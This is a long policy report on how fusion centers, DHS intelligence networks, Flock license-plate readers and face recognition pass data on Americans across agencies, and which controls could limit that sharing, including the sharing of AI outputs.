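These reviews cover little of what happens to a person's name after a center shares it. GAO can trace federal grants into a state's accounts, and a federal inspector general can examine the work of federal employees at a center. Neither routinely checks whether a sheriff's deputy who received a bulletin had a good reason to use it.

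### Watching people who broke no law

In most documented cases where fusion centers and their federal partners monitored lawful activity, that activity was political or religious. The targets came from across the political spectrum.

In 2007 I&A issued a report on who might next lead the Nation of Islam, a Black Muslim group. Officials recalled it within hours because it broke intelligence rules on collecting and sharing information about US citizens, according to the Indianapolis Recorder's *DHS made improper intel report on Nation of Islam*. In 2009 Missouri's fusion center sent police a report saying that militia members often supported third-party candidates or Ron Paul, a Republican member of Congress. The state withdrew it after protests.

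The same year, I&A's representative at Wisconsin's center assessed whether activists on both sides of the abortion debate posed a threat at a rally in the town of Middleton. An internal review found that this broke the department's rules, since the groups posed no danger to homeland security. The analyst had received wrong advice that the work was allowed "to support local police and public safety efforts," CBS News reported. Homeland Security destroyed its copies and gave the analyst more training, but its rules had no effect on the copy kept by the Middleton police, which they could still use. The police refused to release it when a lawyer for some of the activists requested it under Wisconsin's open records law.

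Local police also use the federal network to ask about protests. In November 2011, Chicago police used a Homeland Security "Fusion Desk" to ask how seven other cities were handling Occupy, a movement against economic inequality. They asked whether protesters could camp there, where the protesters were and what charges police had filed (Chicagoist (2012)). A city has good reasons to ask how others deal with a large encampment, and the questions were about policy rather than named people, but the desk's stated mission was national awareness of threats.

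A much larger collection of evidence became public in June 2020, when hackers took files from a company that hosted websites for fusion centers and police. The files, known as BlueLeaks, came from more than 200 organizations. Lucy Parsons Labs, an activist group, argues that they show police obsessed with left-wing movements and passing on baseless warnings that "Antifa" would set off car bombs. This is a critic's interpretation of a very large archive, and fusion centers have to pass on some warnings that turn out to be wrong. But an unfounded warning about car bombs can make officers more likely to treat an ordinary protest as dangerous.

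In September 2025, President Trump signed an order designating antifa, a loose movement of anti-fascist activists, as a domestic terrorist organization. Three days later he signed NSPM-7, a broader directive on political violence. About a month after the first order, the fusion center in the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office sent out a confidential bulletin on antifa. *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the bulletin's sources included right-wing social media accounts. The bulletin called the National Lawyers Guild, a left-leaning legal group, antifa's "legal representative". It also warned about homemade magazines and described inflatable animal costumes as propaganda.

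A White House spokesperson told Sledge that the president's directive concerns people engaged in organized political violence. Some activists have committed violence, and the police need to know about them. The Miami bulletin went much further, giving officers a reason to be suspicious of lawyers and people in costumes. Patel (2026), in *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent*, argues that the administration is turning the cooperation built after September 11 against its political opponents. The Miami center seems to have needed no order to take part. Brendan McQuade, who studies fusion centers at the University of Southern Maine, told Sledge that the center and the FBI were both responding to incentives the president had set.

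Part 23 might not have prevented the bulletin. It would bar the center from using the National Lawyers Guild's defense of protesters as grounds for adding the group to a criminal intelligence database. But a bulletin sent to officers for general awareness is arguably not a database entry, even though it may spread the same suspicion to many more people.

### How secure is the network?

Access limits also depend on the software that enforces them. In March 2023 a contract developer at I&A tried to fix a warning banner on HSIN-Intel and accidentally opened its library to every HSIN user. The developer had never worked with the network before. Staff discovered the error on May 9, during a review of how customers used the site, and corrected it two days later.

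I&A's intelligence oversight officer later found that people had opened 439 intelligence products without permission, a total of 1,525 times. State and local users accounted for 524 of these views, private companies for 518, federal users for 437 and people who weren't US citizens for 46.

The public learned of this in September 2025, when WIRED published an account based on records obtained by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy group. *Sensitive Intel Exposed* (Alger, 2025) describes it as exposing intelligence to "thousands" of users, including data on the surveillance of Americans. That is how many people could have looked, but the harm was probably smaller than the number suggests. About 39% of the products concerned cybersecurity. Only 29 had information about US persons, and 13 of those named individuals. Most of the government users could have applied for access anyway,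 and none of the visitors could download anything.

The inquiry also found a problem that may matter more. I&A staff who write reports are supposed to mark whether they contain personal information, but 12 of the exposed reports named Americans without the right mark. One included a social media post that gave a police officer's home address and phone numbers, and the birth dates and addresses of the officer's family. Many employees thought only data such as Social Security numbers counted as personal, when a name is enough. Software that filtered reports by their marks would have let the 12 through.

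The department's privacy office had rated the incident's impact as minimal to low. The oversight officer realized that the privacy office had not read any of the exposed reports, because it thought only account holders' personal data was at risk. The officer concluded that I&A had broken its own guidelines, since nobody had decided that these recipients needed the information. In May 2024, a year after the exposure ended, Wainstein approved a message to teach employees what counts as personal information.

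Outsiders broke into HSIN in 2026. Starting on May 15, automated systems and analysts flagged signs of an intruder, but staff twice dismissed the alerts as false alarms. They declared a breach on June 4. By then the attackers had altered files on the servers, installed hidden ways back in, stolen files containing login credentials and deleted logs. They also targeted a SharePoint system that agencies use to work together, according to The CyberSec Guru, a security blog. The news site Nextgov first reported the breach on June 30, and Homeland Security confirmed it the next day. The country was hosting the World Cup at the time, and much of the security planning went through HSIN.

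The department described the target as a "specific, unclassified legacy information sharing environment" and saw no sign that the attackers had reached classified networks. Senator Mark Warner responded that the information was still "highly sensitive." TechRepublic's *DHS Confirms Breach of Homeland Security Information Network* (2026) reported on July 6 that investigators were still trying to determine who was responsible and what they might have seen. The deleted logs will make that difficult. The stolen credentials may also have let the attackers use other people's accounts, in which case any surviving logs would make the intrusion look like an authorized analyst reading a report.

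### Fewer staff and new tools

Homeland Security has been losing the people who support and check this work. In July 2025 it planned to shrink I&A from about 1,000 employees to about 275, then paused the plan after police groups and Jewish organizations objected. A July 2026 report from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee was fiercely critical of the administration. It said the department had lost more than 1,300 people who had worked on preventing or responding to terrorism, and that the administration had paused, cancelled or politicized almost $1 billion in security and public safety grants.

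Cuts to I&A on this scale, which some critics of the centers might welcome, don't necessarily reduce sharing, since the network and the state analysts remain. But they can easily reduce the number of federal employees who review a report before it goes out. Those reviewers stopped almost a third of the drafts in the Senate's sample.

Fusion centers bought data analysis software well before today's AI models. Centers in Los Angeles and northern California were using Palantir's products more than a decade ago, and federal grants have helped centers pay for surveillance tools. In 2015 an investigator at Oregon's fusion center tried out Digital Stakeout, a program that finds social media posts by topic and place. The investigator searched for the hashtag #BlackLivesMatter around the state capital and wrote up one of the people it found, Erious Johnson, as a possible threat to police. Johnson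 was the civil rights director of the Oregon Department of Justice, which ran the center. He had posted the logo of the rap group Public Enemy, which shows a figure in a gunsight.

Oregon law forbids police to collect information on people's political views unless they have reasonable grounds to suspect a crime. The attorney general stopped the searches and hired an outside investigator, and the state later settled a lawsuit that Johnson brought. The software had worked as intended, but the center had given it to someone who either didn't know the law or didn't think of it when searching for a hashtag. Johnson worked in the same department as the officers who ran the searches, and so was unusually well placed to find out and complain.

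The centers' current tools are much harder to identify. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that Homeland Security and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal standards for disclosing the AI they use. A state fusion center has no federal duty to publish an AI inventory, even if it pays for its software with a federal grant. Unless state law requires disclosure, the public may have to learn about a center's AI tools from purchasing records, lawsuits or leaks.

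Federal agencies can also send AI output to local officers without involving a fusion center. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* describes Border Patrol units that study financial activity and other data and pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers not suspected of any particular crime. This closely resembles what happened to the machine shop's owner. The officer who makes the stop may never see the analysis behind it, and so can't judge its quality.

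An AI model could strain the review of reports more than any other part of the process. The centers' federal staff filed about 47 drafts a month in the period the Senate studied, but the department still published many reports months late. With a language model, one analyst could produce that many fluent drafts in a day. Reviewers in 2009 could often spot a weak report because it was badly written or obviously pointless. A model can turn a list of recommended books into several confident paragraphs about radicalization, and a tired reviewer may take longer to notice that no evidence supports them. A department could also use AI to check drafts, and it might catch missing privacy marks better than I&A's staff did. But a person would still have to decide whether the government had a legitimate reason to report on the subject.

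### Rules, enforcement and responsibility

The low threshold for suspicious activity reports is a weakness in the rules, at least for people like Wiley Gill. Officials followed the standard they had, and a court upheld it, so better enforcement would not have helped him. The government would have to require more evidence or delete reports sooner once the FBI finds nothing, and with either change it might lose an occasional useful lead. Part 23 has a similar weakness. The Justice Department wrote it for databases, and it does not mention bulletins or emails, although a center can now reach more officers with an email attachment than through a database.

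Most of the problems the Senate found in 2012 were failures to enforce existing rules. The rules protected religious and political activity, and reviewers understood them well enough to cancel the drafts, but Homeland Security kept those drafts and let the same people continue writing new ones. The 2023 exposure began with a coding mistake, which rules can't fully prevent, but the marks were missing because staff had again not followed an instruction already in force.

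Unclear responsibility is harder to fix. In 2023 GAO reported that I&A had not carried out required audits of its information systems and bulk data, and had not decided who should do them. I&A also leads a group that includes the intelligence offices of nine other parts of the department. GAO notes that internal reviews have proposed that I&A oversee these offices more closely, but neither that change nor the audits would give I&A authority over a state center.

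State oversight of fusion centers varies widely. In Maine, state trooper George Loder accused the state's fusion center of keeping information on protesters and lawful gun buyers. A federal jury awarded him $300,000 in 2022 after finding that the state police had retaliated against him, but it did not have to decide whether the center's records were illegal. Maine's legislature had the power to close the center, which no federal official has. The state's House of Representatives voted to do so in 2021, but the Senate refused.

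To get rid of the report, the owner of the machine shop would first have to learn that it existed, and no single office could delete every copy. The Defense Department could correct its own version and tell Homeland Security, which could take its copy off HSIN. The fusion center and the city police would each decide what to do with theirs. Any of these agencies could refuse, as the Middleton police did.

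## Do limits on one police agency hold when its partners are free of them?

Cities and states often restrict how their own police use surveillance tools, but those rules don't bind federal agents or police in other states. License plate readers and face recognition both use AI to interpret images, and records of their use show what happens when a restricted department works with unrestricted ones.

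### How one department searches another's cameras

A license plate reader photographs every car that passes. Flock Safety, the largest supplier, uses software to read the plate, record features such as a roof rack or bumper sticker, and store the result in a central database that police can search. Flock had more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states by August 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley opens investigation into ‘unprecedented’ scale of Flock surveillance* (2026).

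Each customer decides whether anyone else may search its cameras. It can share them with agencies it names, or with police within a certain distance, across its state or across the country. A department that wants to search nationally generally has to open its own cameras in return. National sharing lets a town with a dozen cameras follow a stolen car across several states, but it also lets an officer several states away search the town's cameras for reasons that the town's own police are not allowed to act on.

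### The number in the letter to ICE

In October 2026 about three dozen members of Congress wrote to ICE's acting director, David Venturella, about the agency's use of Flock's cameras. They objected to surveillance without "judicial authorization, contractual safeguards, or public transparency" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants*). In a press release, the letter's organizers, Brittany Pettersen and Raja Krishnamoorthi, cited a "recent investigation" that had uncovered more than 4,000 searches (Targeted News Service).

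That figure appears to come from 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*, published in May 2025. The reporters used a search log that police in Danville, Illinois, released under public records law. It listed searches by departments around the country that included Danville's cameras, from the Biden administration into the first months of the Trump administration. Departments ran more than 4,000 of these searches at the request of federal agents, as a favor to them, or for a possible immigration purpose. The reporters judged this from police statements and from the reason officers must type before each search, such as "immigration" or "ICE WARRANT".

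The count could be too high or too low. ICE also investigates smuggling and other crimes, so a search labeled "ICE" may have had nothing to do with deportation. An officer helping ICE, on the other hand, may have typed only "investigation". The searches took place before Flock added most of its safeguards, so the count can't show whether those safeguards worked.

### What the Washington logs showed

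The most careful audit comes from Washington State, where the Keep Washington Working law restricts police from helping with civil immigration enforcement. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), from the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, compares the partners each police department had listed with the agencies that had searched its cameras. Researchers requested records from 48 police agencies and received them from more than 30.

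At least eight departments shared their cameras directly with the Border Patrol at some point in 2025. The Border Patrol also searched the cameras of at least ten that had not explicitly agreed to it. Between May 9 and August 24, its agents ran thousands of searches that reached Washington cameras. They gave "immigration" as the reason for some, but for others they gave "narcotics trafficking" or "money laundering", which Washington police may lawfully help investigate. The researchers couldn't tell whether Flock had given the Border Patrol access or the departments had ticked a box for national sharing without realizing what it did.

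Washington officers seldom searched openly on ICE's behalf. In the clearest case, a user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches on May 23 and gave "ICE" as the reason. They covered 89 networks, each of which is one customer's set of cameras. Police elsewhere in the country ran thousands of searches for immigration-related reasons, and these reached the cameras of 19 Washington agencies. The state law restricts Washington officers but not police from other states who search the same cameras.

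The same thing happened with abortion, which Washington law protects. On May 9 a Texas sheriff's office searched cameras in the Washington town of Prosser, giving the reason as "had an abortion, search for female".

Many departments did not know who was using their cameras. Officials in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood learned of the Border Patrol's searches from the researchers and changed their programs within days, according to Government Technology's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies*. Auburn and Lakewood were among the departments that had direct sharing with the Border Patrol switched on, so a department may have sharing on without anyone there remembering agreeing to it.

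Flock gives its customers monthly logs of searches, but the police departments in Arlington, Everett, Kent, Medina and Tukwila evidently never opened theirs. They refused to release logs of outside searches, arguing that the logs were not public records because the departments had never consulted them. Outside auditors read the FBI's section 702 search logs, but these departments apparently had nobody assigned to read theirs.

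### Where a limit held

The researchers named three agencies whose logs showed neither Border Patrol searches nor searches by other police for immigration enforcement: Olympia, Mount Vernon and Kittitas County. They thought the likely reason was that all three shared only with other agencies in Washington. The report's own appendix doesn't bear this out for Kittitas County, which listed partners outside the state and supplied only one month of logs. Five police departments with fuller records listed no partners outside Washington:

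| Department | Period of logs | Border Patrol searches | Other immigration-related searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olympia | January–July 2025 | No | No |
| Mount Vernon | January–July 2025 | No | No |
| Lynnwood | July–mid-August 2025 | No | Yes |
| Prosser | December 2024–May 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Renton | January–August 2025 | Yes | Yes |

Even Mount Vernon is a doubtful case. In July, Kent police ran a search labeled "HSI assist" that reached Mount Vernon's cameras. HSI is Homeland Security Investigations, the branch of ICE that traditionally handles trafficking and similar crimes. By then, however, ICE had reportedly moved most of HSI's staff to deportation work.

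Olympia is the best remaining example of a limit that worked, and it did so for at least seven months. A short list of partners wasn't enough in Renton, where the police had listed no outside partners but outsiders searched their cameras anyway. Renton officers' own searches reached up to 6,511 networks, although only 91 organizations were listed as sharing with the department. Olympia probably did better because Flock's software blocked outside users, whatever reason they might enter for a search.

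Santa Cruz, California, chose even tighter settings. An NPR report archived by Stealth Edit Watch says that the police left Flock's national and statewide search networks, shared data with only two local agencies and kept it for 14 days instead of 30. The city still voted to end its contract in early 2026, partly because council members no longer trusted the company.

### Flock's reply

Flock told the *Atlantic* in November 2026 that it was the only major company in its business without a Homeland Security contract. That may well be true, but the searches in the Danville log came from local police, who do have contracts with Flock. Its statement also implies that its main competitors sell to Homeland Security, so even a complete ban on federal use of Flock's cameras would leave ICE with other sources of plate data.

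Flock has been wrong about its federal ties before. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, denied having federal contracts, then acknowledged in August 2025 that the company had run pilot programs with CBP and Homeland Security Investigations. He admitted that Flock "clearly communicated poorly" and had not set up separate permissions for federal users (Michigan Public (2026)). When the police chief in Loveland, Colorado, asked about federal access, Flock said that federal agencies no longer had any, according to the ACLU of Maine.

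Flock Safety's *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) accused the Washington researchers of many errors but did not dispute that the Border Patrol had run the searches. It said customers control their own sharing. It also said Flock had removed federal agencies from its national and statewide searches and added filters that block searches containing terms related to immigration or reproductive health care from reaching cameras in states that forbid such searches.

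Removing federal agencies is a much stronger safeguard than the filters, which depend on what the officer types rather than on who is searching. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told the *Atlantic* that some officers had given their reason as "LOL" or "hehehe". The filters also make the logs less useful as evidence, because a drop in searches that mention immigration could mean either that officers have stopped helping ICE or that they have stopped giving immigration as the reason.

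Searches for ICE continued after the changes. *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* (2026) cites public records showing that officers at Florida's wildlife agency ran 38 immigration-related searches in January 2026, reaching thousands of networks. Florida has joined ICE's 287(g) program, so the searches were probably lawful there. If the filters worked, the searches skipped cameras in states that forbid them, so the number alone isn't evidence that the safeguards failed. S.T.O.P., a group that campaigns against police surveillance, reported that police in New York, where state politics are very different, had also searched Flock for ICE.

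Search logs may also miss some of what ICE learns. Flock's cameras can automatically compare each passing plate with the FBI's lists of wanted vehicles, so no officer has to type a reason for the check. *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (Maass, 2026) found that one list in use across the country targets immigrants on ICE's behalf.

Local governments have responded mainly by cutting off access to their data or ending their contracts. Richmond, Virginia, ended federal access to its data in 2025, according to the Office of Rep. Krishnamoorthi. Woodburn, Oregon, suspended its cameras for 60 days as a precaution, although its mayor said there was no proof of abuse (Immigration Policy Tracking Project). The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm, keeps a list of canceled contracts. The October entries include Oneida County, Wisconsin, whose captain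 of investigations could not say with confidence "where all that data is going".

At a September 2026 congressional hearing, Senator Josh Hawley criticized plate reader companies for relying on police to catch their own misuse (Robles (2026), in *Flock camera systems receive bipartisan scrutiny from senators*). But federal agencies may soon have less need to ask local police for help, because the FBI plans to get direct access to a large network of cameras (Wu (2026), in *House Democrat presses FBI on license plate readers*).

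### Face recognition under local bans

Police departments can exchange face recognition results without a shared network. An officer can email a photo to a colleague in a department that has the software and receive a name in reply.

San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in 2019, and Austin, Texas, did the same in 2020. In May 2024 the Washington Post reported that officers in both cities had asked neighboring departments to run searches for them. Austin officers had received results at least 13 times from police in Leander, a nearby town that used Clearview AI, a service that matches faces against billions of photos collected from the internet. In one case an Austin officer replied "That's him!" to the pictures Leander sent, and the man was later charged with assault. San Francisco officers had made at least five requests, none of which produced a match.

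The Austin and San Francisco police departments both said they had not authorized the searches. Austin's department promised to review the cases for violations of city rules. San Francisco's department acknowledged that the requests broke city law, but the city did not penalize the department, which would not say whether it had disciplined anyone.

Thirteen searches in about four years is a small number for a city of almost a million people. The Post's totals are minimums, since they count only requests that left a trace in police records. But the bans probably reduced the use of face recognition considerably, because an officer who has to find a willing colleague at another agency will usually do so only when a case seems worth the trouble.

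San Francisco anticipated this problem. Its ordinance covers information obtained from face recognition as well as the software itself, so the police can't lawfully ask someone else for a match. They may use a result they didn't request if they record it. This exception became important in 2020, when analysts at the region's fusion center saw a police bulletin about a gun suspect, ran the photo through face recognition and sent back a possible name. The police said they had never asked for a search. In the five later cases the ordinance clearly applied, but the city did not enforce it. The ordinance goes further than the published clauses of OpenAI's Pentagon contract, which don't limit who may receive the model's output.

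In New Orleans the partner was Project NOLA, a private nonprofit with its own cameras and face recognition software. The city banned most face recognition in 2020, then relaxed the rule in 2022 so that police could request searches through a state fusion center for certain serious crimes. The Post reported in May 2025 that officers had also been getting automatic alerts from Project NOLA. The alerts had played a part in at least 34 arrests since early 2023. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused them in April 2025 until the department could be sure they were legal.

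### State laws on sharing police data

A city council can restrict only its own police, whereas a state legislature can restrict every local department in the state. These four states have taken different approaches:

| State | What the law restricts | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Giving plate data to federal agencies or to police in other states | The attorney general can sue; no regular state audits |
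| Illinois | Using plate data to enforce abortion or immigration laws; police elsewhere must promise in writing not to | The Secretary of State has audited departments |
| Virginia | Using plate readers except for certain crimes and a few other purposes | Departments audit themselves and report to the state police |
| Washington | Helping with civil immigration enforcement, by plate reader or otherwise | The attorney general can sue |

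California's 2015 law is the oldest of the plate reader laws, and departments have broken it repeatedly. In June 2025 CalMatters reported that police in Southern California had shared plate data with federal agents more than 100 times in one month. The San Francisco Standard found that police in other states had run about 1.6 million searches of San Francisco's data, of which at least 19 mentioned ICE. Most of the unlawful sharing in San Francisco therefore probably concerned ordinary crimes such as car theft, and departments may have found it easy to overlook a rule that made those crimes harder to solve.

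Some departments disagreed about what the law meant. The law allows sharing with a "public agency", and the attorney general told police in 2023 that this term excludes federal agencies and agencies in other states. El Cajon kept sharing across state lines, and the attorney general sued the city in October 2025. The same month, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required random state audits. *Sen. Schiff questions Flock Safety over ICE access to license plate reader* (Coffey, 2026) still described compliance as inconsistent in September 2026.

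Illinois got results faster. Its law took effect in January 2024, and in June 2025 the Secretary of State, Alexi Giannoulias, announced that police in Mount Prospect had broken it by letting outside agencies search their data for immigration purposes. Garcia and Krishnamoorthi (2025) cited that finding when they began a congressional inquiry into Flock. Giannoulias's office then audited other departments and found in August that CBP had gained access to Illinois data. Flock paused its federal pilots across the country the same day. The Institute for Justice predicted in *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025) that the pause would do little to protect privacy. The pause did not stop local police from running searches on ICE's behalf, but it ended a form of access that many police chiefs had not known about.

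Illinois probably did better because an official with no role in policing checked the logs and then pressed the vendor, which could change the settings for every department at once, whereas California's attorney general has to sue cities one at a time. The Washington researchers cite evidence that departments regularly violate the laws of all three other states, though Virginia's had been in force for less than four months when they wrote. Direct federal access to Flock's network has fallen since 2025. The published counts don't show whether local police are also running fewer searches for ICE, because the counts cover different departments and months.

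State driver records have proved at least as hard to restrict. In 2025 Washington's licensing department suspended 14 federal agencies' accounts on its driver database, but federal agents could still get registration records through Nlets, a network that police in every state use to exchange records. *Stopping the DMV-to-DHS Data Pipeline* (Marcos, 2026) describes immigration agents who notice a car, look up its owner in a state registry and check the name against their own databases, all within minutes. According to a November 2025 letter to governors released by Sen. Wyden's office, 41 states also share driver's license photos through Nlets, and federal agencies can run face recognition on them. Many states have since taken steps to limit what they send.

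### How far this applies to language models

Face recognition is a closer comparison for language models than plate readers are. Leander's police had their own Clearview account, so an Austin officer could get a search by asking a colleague there to run it. Similarly, if a city forbids its police to profile residents with AI, the county sheriff may still have a ChatGPT account and could use it to produce a profile and email it to a city officer who asked. The vendor would see an ordinary request from a customer in good standing.

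A search by Renton's police could reach thousands of networks because Flock's customers had pooled their records. A sheriff's ChatGPT account doesn't give access to other departments' files, but a model connected to a pooled database would. An officer could ask in plain English where a car had been, and the answer might include records from cameras in states that forbid such a search.

An officer who asks another department to run a language model also has to send more information than one who asks for a face or plate search. A face search needs one photo and a plate search needs a few characters, because what the officer wants is in someone else's database. A language model can tell a detective little about a suspect without the case file, and confidentiality rules may prevent the detective from emailing that file to another department. The detective may also have less reason to ask, since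 several companies sell models that do similar work. Police banned from using one vendor's model are therefore more likely to switch vendors than to borrow another department's account, but a ban on a whole kind of use, like the bans on face recognition, would still give them a reason to ask another department for help.

Researchers could study Flock because its logs record who searched and why, and because state laws often require police to release them. A language model's log could be better evidence, since it can contain the whole request instead of a word or two about the reason. But outsiders may find it much harder to obtain, especially from a federal agency, and GSA's March draft would have kept even the vendor's staff from reading it in most cases. The log may also omit the most important fact, which is who the work was for. If a sheriff's analyst uploads a case file and asks for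 a summary, the entry will name the analyst, but it may not mention that a detective in the next city requested the summary.

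## Which controls can follow a model, a dataset or an output?

Usage logs are one of several controls that a vendor or agency can use to keep a limit in place. Each control has gaps, which depend on whether it attaches to the tool, the data or the output. This table gives a rough idea of who might notice if someone got around each control, and who could respond:

| Control | Who might notice | Who could act |
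| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate accounts | The vendor or the agency running the platform | Either can close an account |
| Classifiers and usage logs | Whoever runs them or audits them | The vendor or the agency |
| Access tags and separate storage | The agency that holds the data | The same agency |
| Redisclosure ban | The recipient, and often nobody else | The sender, or a court if a statute applies |
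| Originator-control marking | The originator, if its report turns up elsewhere | The originator, by sharing less in future |
| Label on source and permitted use | Anyone who reads the output | The reader or the reader's supervisor |
| Contract term on onward sharing | The vendor, if someone tells it | The vendor, but only against its customer |

### Controls on the tool

Separate accounts are the simplest way to enforce an agency-specific limit. The vendor gives each agency its own logins and storage. If the vendor ties the logins to the agency's staff directory, an employee on loan from another agency can lose access the day the loan ends. Separate accounts keep out people without logins, but they don't stop an account holder from running a search for someone else. An agency could require staff to enter a case number and the office that requested the search, though users of license plate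 readers don't always log a real reason.

A classifier reads each request, and sometimes the answer, and estimates the chance that either breaks a rule. If the estimate is high enough, the software blocks the request or flags it for a person to check. Screening is difficult when violations are rare. Suppose an agency sends 100,000 requests a day and 10 break the rules. A classifier that catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. Someone has to read them, and on a classified system that person needs a security clearance. The vendor can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the classifier will then miss more violations.

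Usage logs help most when outsiders read them, as the Justice Department's auditors do with the FBI's section 702 searches. A vendor that can't see an agency's logs could ask for a contract that has the agency's inspector general audit them and report any violations to the vendor, without revealing what analysts asked.

Suspending service is a vendor's most powerful and most disruptive option. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes fears that contractors could "shut off or restrict these systems for arbitrary reasons". It notes that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, which the Army licenses to analyze satellite and drone imagery. The Pentagon might more readily accept a contract that lets the vendor suspend only one account or feature, after giving notice and with an exception for military operations already under way.

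Suspension also stops only the vendor's own product, even if an agency combines it with other companies' tools. Sharma (2026), in *The Immigration Enforcement Hydra Without a Kill Switch*, argues that nobody can switch off automated immigration enforcement.

### Controls on the data

An access tag is attached to a record and lists who may open it and for what purpose. When someone asks for the record, the software compares the tag with that person's agency, role and assignment. The shipping records in the machine shop case might carry a tag limiting access to Defense Department staff working on foreign intelligence.

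AI assistants make tags harder to manage. An assistant should retrieve only what the person using it may see, and any summary it writes should carry the strictest tag among its sources. A summary of 40 documents would be restricted even if only one of them was, so staff will be tempted to remove the tag. A Senate bill would order a review of whether access controls are adequate for AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

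Tags also depend on software that reads them and on people applying them correctly, which Homeland Security's intelligence staff did not always do. When an analyst copies a paragraph into an email, the tag is usually not copied with it.

Segregation means storing sensitive data separately, so that a user or model with access to the main database can't reach it. It is a strong control if an agency does it early, but HHS's trouble with Medicaid data shows how hard it can be later. Separating data is harder still once the agency has tuned a model on it.

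A redisclosure ban forbids someone who receives data from passing it on. The Privacy Act's matching agreements include one, but a statute can bind more people than an agreement between two agencies. For example, federal law generally bars federal, state and local authorities from using a patient's addiction treatment records to investigate or prosecute that patient unless the patient consents or a court allows it. That restriction applies even to a police department that received the record third-hand. Congress protected these records because people might otherwise avoid treatment, and it has seldom protected other personal data as strongly.

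Violations of a redisclosure ban are hard to detect because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Companies that rent out mailing lists add a few invented names and watch for mail sent to those names. An agency could do the same with some shared files, but putting invented people in a file that police use to find suspects would be unwise.

### Controls on the output

Intelligence agencies already have a way to control reports after sending them. Under Executive Order 13526, an agency that receives classified information may generally pass it to another agency unless the originating agency has marked it as needing permission, usually with the label "originator controlled" (ORCON). Agencies can also limit sensitive unclassified reports to federal employees or to a list of named recipients. FBI documents have long carried a notice that they are on loan and that the recipient may not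 distribute them outside its own agency.

These markings can slow urgent work. An officer who wants to warn a city about a threat at midnight may first have to find someone at another agency to approve the warning. The 9/11 Commission criticized a "need-to-know" culture that kept agencies from sharing information, and marking every AI output this way would bring some of that culture back. Marking only reports that name a US person would make more sense.

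A marking has much less force outside the federal government. A federal employee who ignores one can face discipline, but a city police officer may face no penalty unless the city has agreed to follow federal markings. The originating agency can refuse to send the officer's department anything else, but the department might then go without information it needs.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's label marks a report as machine-produced. A label on the machine shop report would be more useful if it stated that a model drafted the report from shipping and payment records, that an analyst edited it, and that nobody had checked whether the owner knew where the parts were going. It could also state that recipients may use the report to investigate smuggling but not to monitor the owner for other reasons. A label can't stop anyone who decides to ignore it, but it could keep a careful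 officer from treating a weak inference as an established fact.

The Senate's intelligence bill would require labels on AI outputs that help select targets for lethal strikes, but would only order a review of labeling policy for other intelligence. Many more Americans are likely to appear in other intelligence reports than in targeting outputs. Labels also tend to disappear when someone enters a name from a report in a new database, so an agency could require each entry to link to the report it came from.

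A contract could restrict onward sharing directly. For instance, it could let an agency send outputs that name US persons only to recipients who agree in writing to follow the same limits and impose them on anyone they share with. Illinois already requires written promises about plate reader data, so such a term is plausible. The parties would have to define "output" carefully, because an analyst may rewrite every sentence of a draft and still keep a name that the model found. They would also need exceptions for emergencies and for laws that require agencies to share, including the military's duty to pass relevant intelligence to civilian law enforcement. A broad exception for those laws could allow much of the sharing that the vendor hoped to prevent.

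### What GAO found in OMB's guidance

OMB sets AI policy for most federal agencies, so it could require some of these controls across many agencies at once. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines how well OMB's guidance protects privacy. In January 2025, 12 experts on a three-day online panel held by GAO identified 10 privacy risks and 13 challenges in dealing with them. GAO set aside three challenges that OMB couldn't reasonably be expected to address and compared the other 10 with OMB's guidance as of January 2026.

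OMB's guidance fully addressed two of the ten challenges: finding staff with the right skills and building privacy protections that work across many AI systems. It partly addressed the other eight. For example, OMB tells agencies to track the datasets they use for AI but doesn't discuss isolating the sensitive parts. It also doesn't specify which privacy risks agencies should consider when they update their policies. GAO recommended that OMB fill these gaps, either with new guidance or, for most of them, by helping agencies share what they have learned. OMB did not comment on the draft, and GAO lists both recommendations as open.

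GAO assessed the guidance and not what agencies did with it, so the score of two out of ten is weak evidence of how well agencies protect privacy in practice. OMB got full credit on skills because it told agencies to train and recruit people, whether or not they have done so. The "partly addressed" rating could also cover anything from a small gap to a large one.

The experts warned that routine uses under the Privacy Act could let agencies use personal data in AI more extensively than intended, a problem that matters a great deal for sharing. GAO's score doesn't cover this problem, because the experts raised it as part of a wider challenge, gaps in the law, which is not among the ten that GAO scored. OMB can't amend the Act, but it reviews routine uses and could press agencies to write narrower ones.

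### What inventories and assessments reveal

Most agencies must publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. These inventories can reveal a shared tool if both agencies describe it, as CBP and ICE did with Mobile Fortify. However, the requirement exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so the public wouldn't find the model from the machine shop case in an inventory. Homeland Security wouldn't have to list it either, because it received a report and never used the model.

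Agencies also have to assess the impact of high-impact AI. According to GAO, the assessment must consider whether the data suits the purpose and how the system could affect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. An agency that can't inspect a vendor's model has to test it another way, for example by sending it questions and checking the answers. But an agency may not finish its assessment in time, as happened with Mobile Fortify.

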